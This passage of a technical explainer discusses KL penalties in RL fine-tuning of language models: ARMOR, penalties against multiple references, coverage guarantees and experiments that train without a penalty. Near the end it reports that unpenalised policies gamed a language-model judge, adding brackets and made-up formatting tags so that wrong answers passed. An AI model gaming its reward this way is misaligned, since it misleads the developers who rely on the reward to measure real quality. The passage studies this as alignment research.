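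Training then resumed from the best checkpoint, with a KL penalty that used this checkpoint as the reference. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the collapse. At β = 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. With the original base model as the reference, accuracy deteriorated rapidly.

Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reverse KL divergence, which rises only slightly when a policy loses solutions. Suppose a policy abandons 90% of the reference's responses, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion. Its divergence from the reference is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.0023, so even a small gain in accuracy can outweigh it. The penalty rises to 0.23 at β = 0.1 and to 2.3 at β = 1, where no gain in accuracy could outweigh it. In their measurements, a larger β sharply reduced the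 reverse divergence, but the forward divergence, which grows when the policy drops the reference's solutions, fell much more slowly.

This can't be the whole explanation. The main runs added GRPO's estimate to the loss, and its average gradient is that of the per-token forward divergence. The same pattern appeared with another estimate, which does follow the reverse divergence. This is probably because both estimates use only text that the current policy writes. If the policy no longer begins a certain kind of solution, it can't learn from either estimate how that solution continues.

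ARMOR restores the missing text by adding, for each problem, one correct response from the reference model to the group that the policy learns from. It also changes the update to optimise a mixture of the policy and the reference. After 200 more steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 37.0% to 48.1% in 220 steps. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which inflates those figures, but the models also gained 2.9 and 6.4 points on AIME 2025.

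Adding the responses was enough to prevent the collapse, but the modified update without them raised the peak and eventually failed. ARMOR also skips every problem for which the reference produces no correct response, so some of the stability may come from the choice of training problems.

Resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps improved ARMOR further. Both sets of experiments show that moving the reference can help, but they differ on whether a penalty around the new reference is enough, perhaps because their settings differed. Ackermann and colleagues' policies were exploiting errors in a learned reward, while Huang, Wu and colleagues' policy was losing solutions under a correct reward. Anchoring to the best checkpoint avoids pulling the policy back towards a weaker model, but with the usual penalty alone, the policy can still lose most of what made that checkpoint good.

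### Several references at once

A developer might penalise distance from several models, for example one trained for helpfulness and another for safety. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact target. Let the references be π₁ to π_K, with weights α₁ to α_K that add up to 1. The weighted penalty is

Σ αᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = Σ π(y) · [ln π(y) − Σ αᵢ · ln πᵢ(y)].

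The inner sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, the product of the πᵢ(y), each raised to the power αᵢ. Dividing this product by F, its sum over all responses, gives a probability distribution g, and the penalty becomes KL(π ‖ g) − ln F. Since ln F doesn't depend on π, training with several references is the same as training with the single reference g, and the target is proportional to g(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

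With a geometric mean, one reference model can nearly rule out a response by giving it a very low probability. Suppose two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.2 and 10⁻¹⁰. Their geometric mean is 0.0000045, before dividing by F. The response would need a reward about 10β higher to become as likely as one to which both references give 0.1. Reducing the weight of the model that gives the low probability weakens this effect. If its weight were only 0.1, the mean would be 0.023.

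Before this result, Le and colleagues used an approximation whose solution is a weighted harmonic mean. In the same example, the harmonic mean is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the approximation makes the veto much stronger than the stated objective requires.

With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average, which is 0.1 in the example. A response keeps a meaningful probability if any one model supports it. This preserves unusual good answers, but also each model's faults. If one reference gives an exploit a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, the average is about 0.0005 and the geometric mean is 0.000001.

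Whether the geometric mean helps depends on why a reference gives an answer a low probability. If the low probability reflects real caution, the geometric mean helps for much the same reason as the pessimistic imitator's lowest estimate, but if it only reflects a different style or weaker knowledge, one reference can suppress good answers. Using several references under reverse KL can therefore suppress a fault found in only one of them, but not a fault they all share. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real models disagree in a useful way.

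### What coverage guarantees say

Any reference also limits what developers can learn about the reward, because it usually generates the responses that people compare. Theorists describe this limit with a coverage coefficient. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define the coverage of a desired policy π̃ by a policy π as

Cov(π̃ | π) = Σ π̃(y) · [π̃(y)/π(y)].

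The coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the desired policy from the policy that generated the data, so it is 1 when the two policies match. Suppose the desired policy gives a good answer 90% of the time. The coefficient is about 8 if the policy that generated the data gave that answer 10% of the time, and about 81 if it gave that answer 1% of the time.

For one method that learns from a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall is proportional to Cov/√n. If the good answer is ten times rarer in the data, developers therefore need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Coverage is measured against the policy developers want to reach, so a fluent reference policy that never attempts the right kind of answer can still be a poor source of data.

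The KL penalty improves matters because it rules out extreme targets. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response's target probability can exceed exp(R/β) times its reference probability. Huang, Li and colleagues use a similar limit on the candidate policies to prove that any policy close to the best value of the objective must also cover the target reasonably well:

Cov(π* | π) ≤ 1 + κ · (shortfall of π)/β, where κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − ln x) and x = exp(2R/β).

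This fails without a penalty. If one response gets slightly more reward than another, a policy that always gives the second is nearly optimal, but data sampled from it would never include the first.

Developers can reuse imperfect reward models, such as those from another language or a related task. They can train a policy on each one, see which policy people prefer, and collect new comparisons using that policy. A good policy should produce many of the responses that the ideal policy would, so an imperfect reward can still speed up learning.

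The guarantee is strong only when β is large. With R = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the coverage coefficient is at most 1.09 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the bound is about 49 million, which is too large to be useful in practice.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves a different bound on the shortfall, proportional to C/(β · n), where C is the largest factor by which any policy within a given KL distance could raise the probability of any response. The improvement from 1/√n to 1/n is valuable in theory, but the constants are large. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, C = 10 and a modest class of candidate reward functions, about 14 million comparisons would be needed to reduce the bound to 1, the whole range of the reward.

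A finite C is also a strong assumption. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy only 0.006 nats from the reference made some responses 1,000 times more likely, so C would have to be at least 1,000. The average ratio that Huang, Li and colleagues use is only about 2 in the same case.

Coverage results are thus a reason for developers to choose a reference policy that already produces some good responses, and to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Developers can't use these results alone to decide how large a KL budget to allow, because that also depends on the amount of data. The results are also about how many comparisons are needed to estimate people's preferences, so they don't help if those preferences differ from what the designers want.

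### Training without a penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work on verifiable rewards has generally dropped the KL penalty to let models move further from their starting point, citing the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The Kimi team's 2025 report kept the penalty for stability. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Huang, Wu and colleagues used, omits it, while DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001. These are all 2025 recipes for training reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how laboratories now train on learned models of human preference, where the case for a penalty is stronger.

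An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much depends on the reward. They trained small Qwen models on GSM8K and checked answers with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Source of the correctness reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
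| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, dropping the KL penalty did not harm the larger model and helped the smaller one, but with the judge, it cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained without the penalty learned to add brackets and made-up formatting tags that confused the judge. The researchers did not tune β for these tests, and the larger model's results come from single runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

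Even without a penalty, other features of training slow the policy's movement. Clipping limits how much each batch can change a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the batch, not the original model, so it slows drift without limiting how far the policy can eventually move. If each batch can multiply a token's probability by up to 1.2, a token that starts at 0.001 could approach certainty in 38 batches.

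Training the policy on its own fresh samples also restrains it, because very rare behaviours then have little chance to spread. This restraint is weaker in asynchronous training, where generation and updating run in parallel, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can help stabilise training in that setting, which is one practical reason to keep the penalty even when the reward comes from an answer key.

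Short training is probably the most important limit. Stopping early can have much the same effect as a penalty, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Huang, Wu and colleagues took their best unpenalised checkpoints after 140 steps for one model and 70 for the other. But developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop. A set of new problems can provide one cheaply for mathematics, but open-ended answers require fresh human judgements.

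Dropping the penalty frees the memory that the reference model would occupy and removes one cause of stagnation. It also removes the only term in the objective that favors keeping abilities the original model had but the reward does not measure. Training can then improve some abilities while others decline, even if the reward rule is correct. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems without any penalty, its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.
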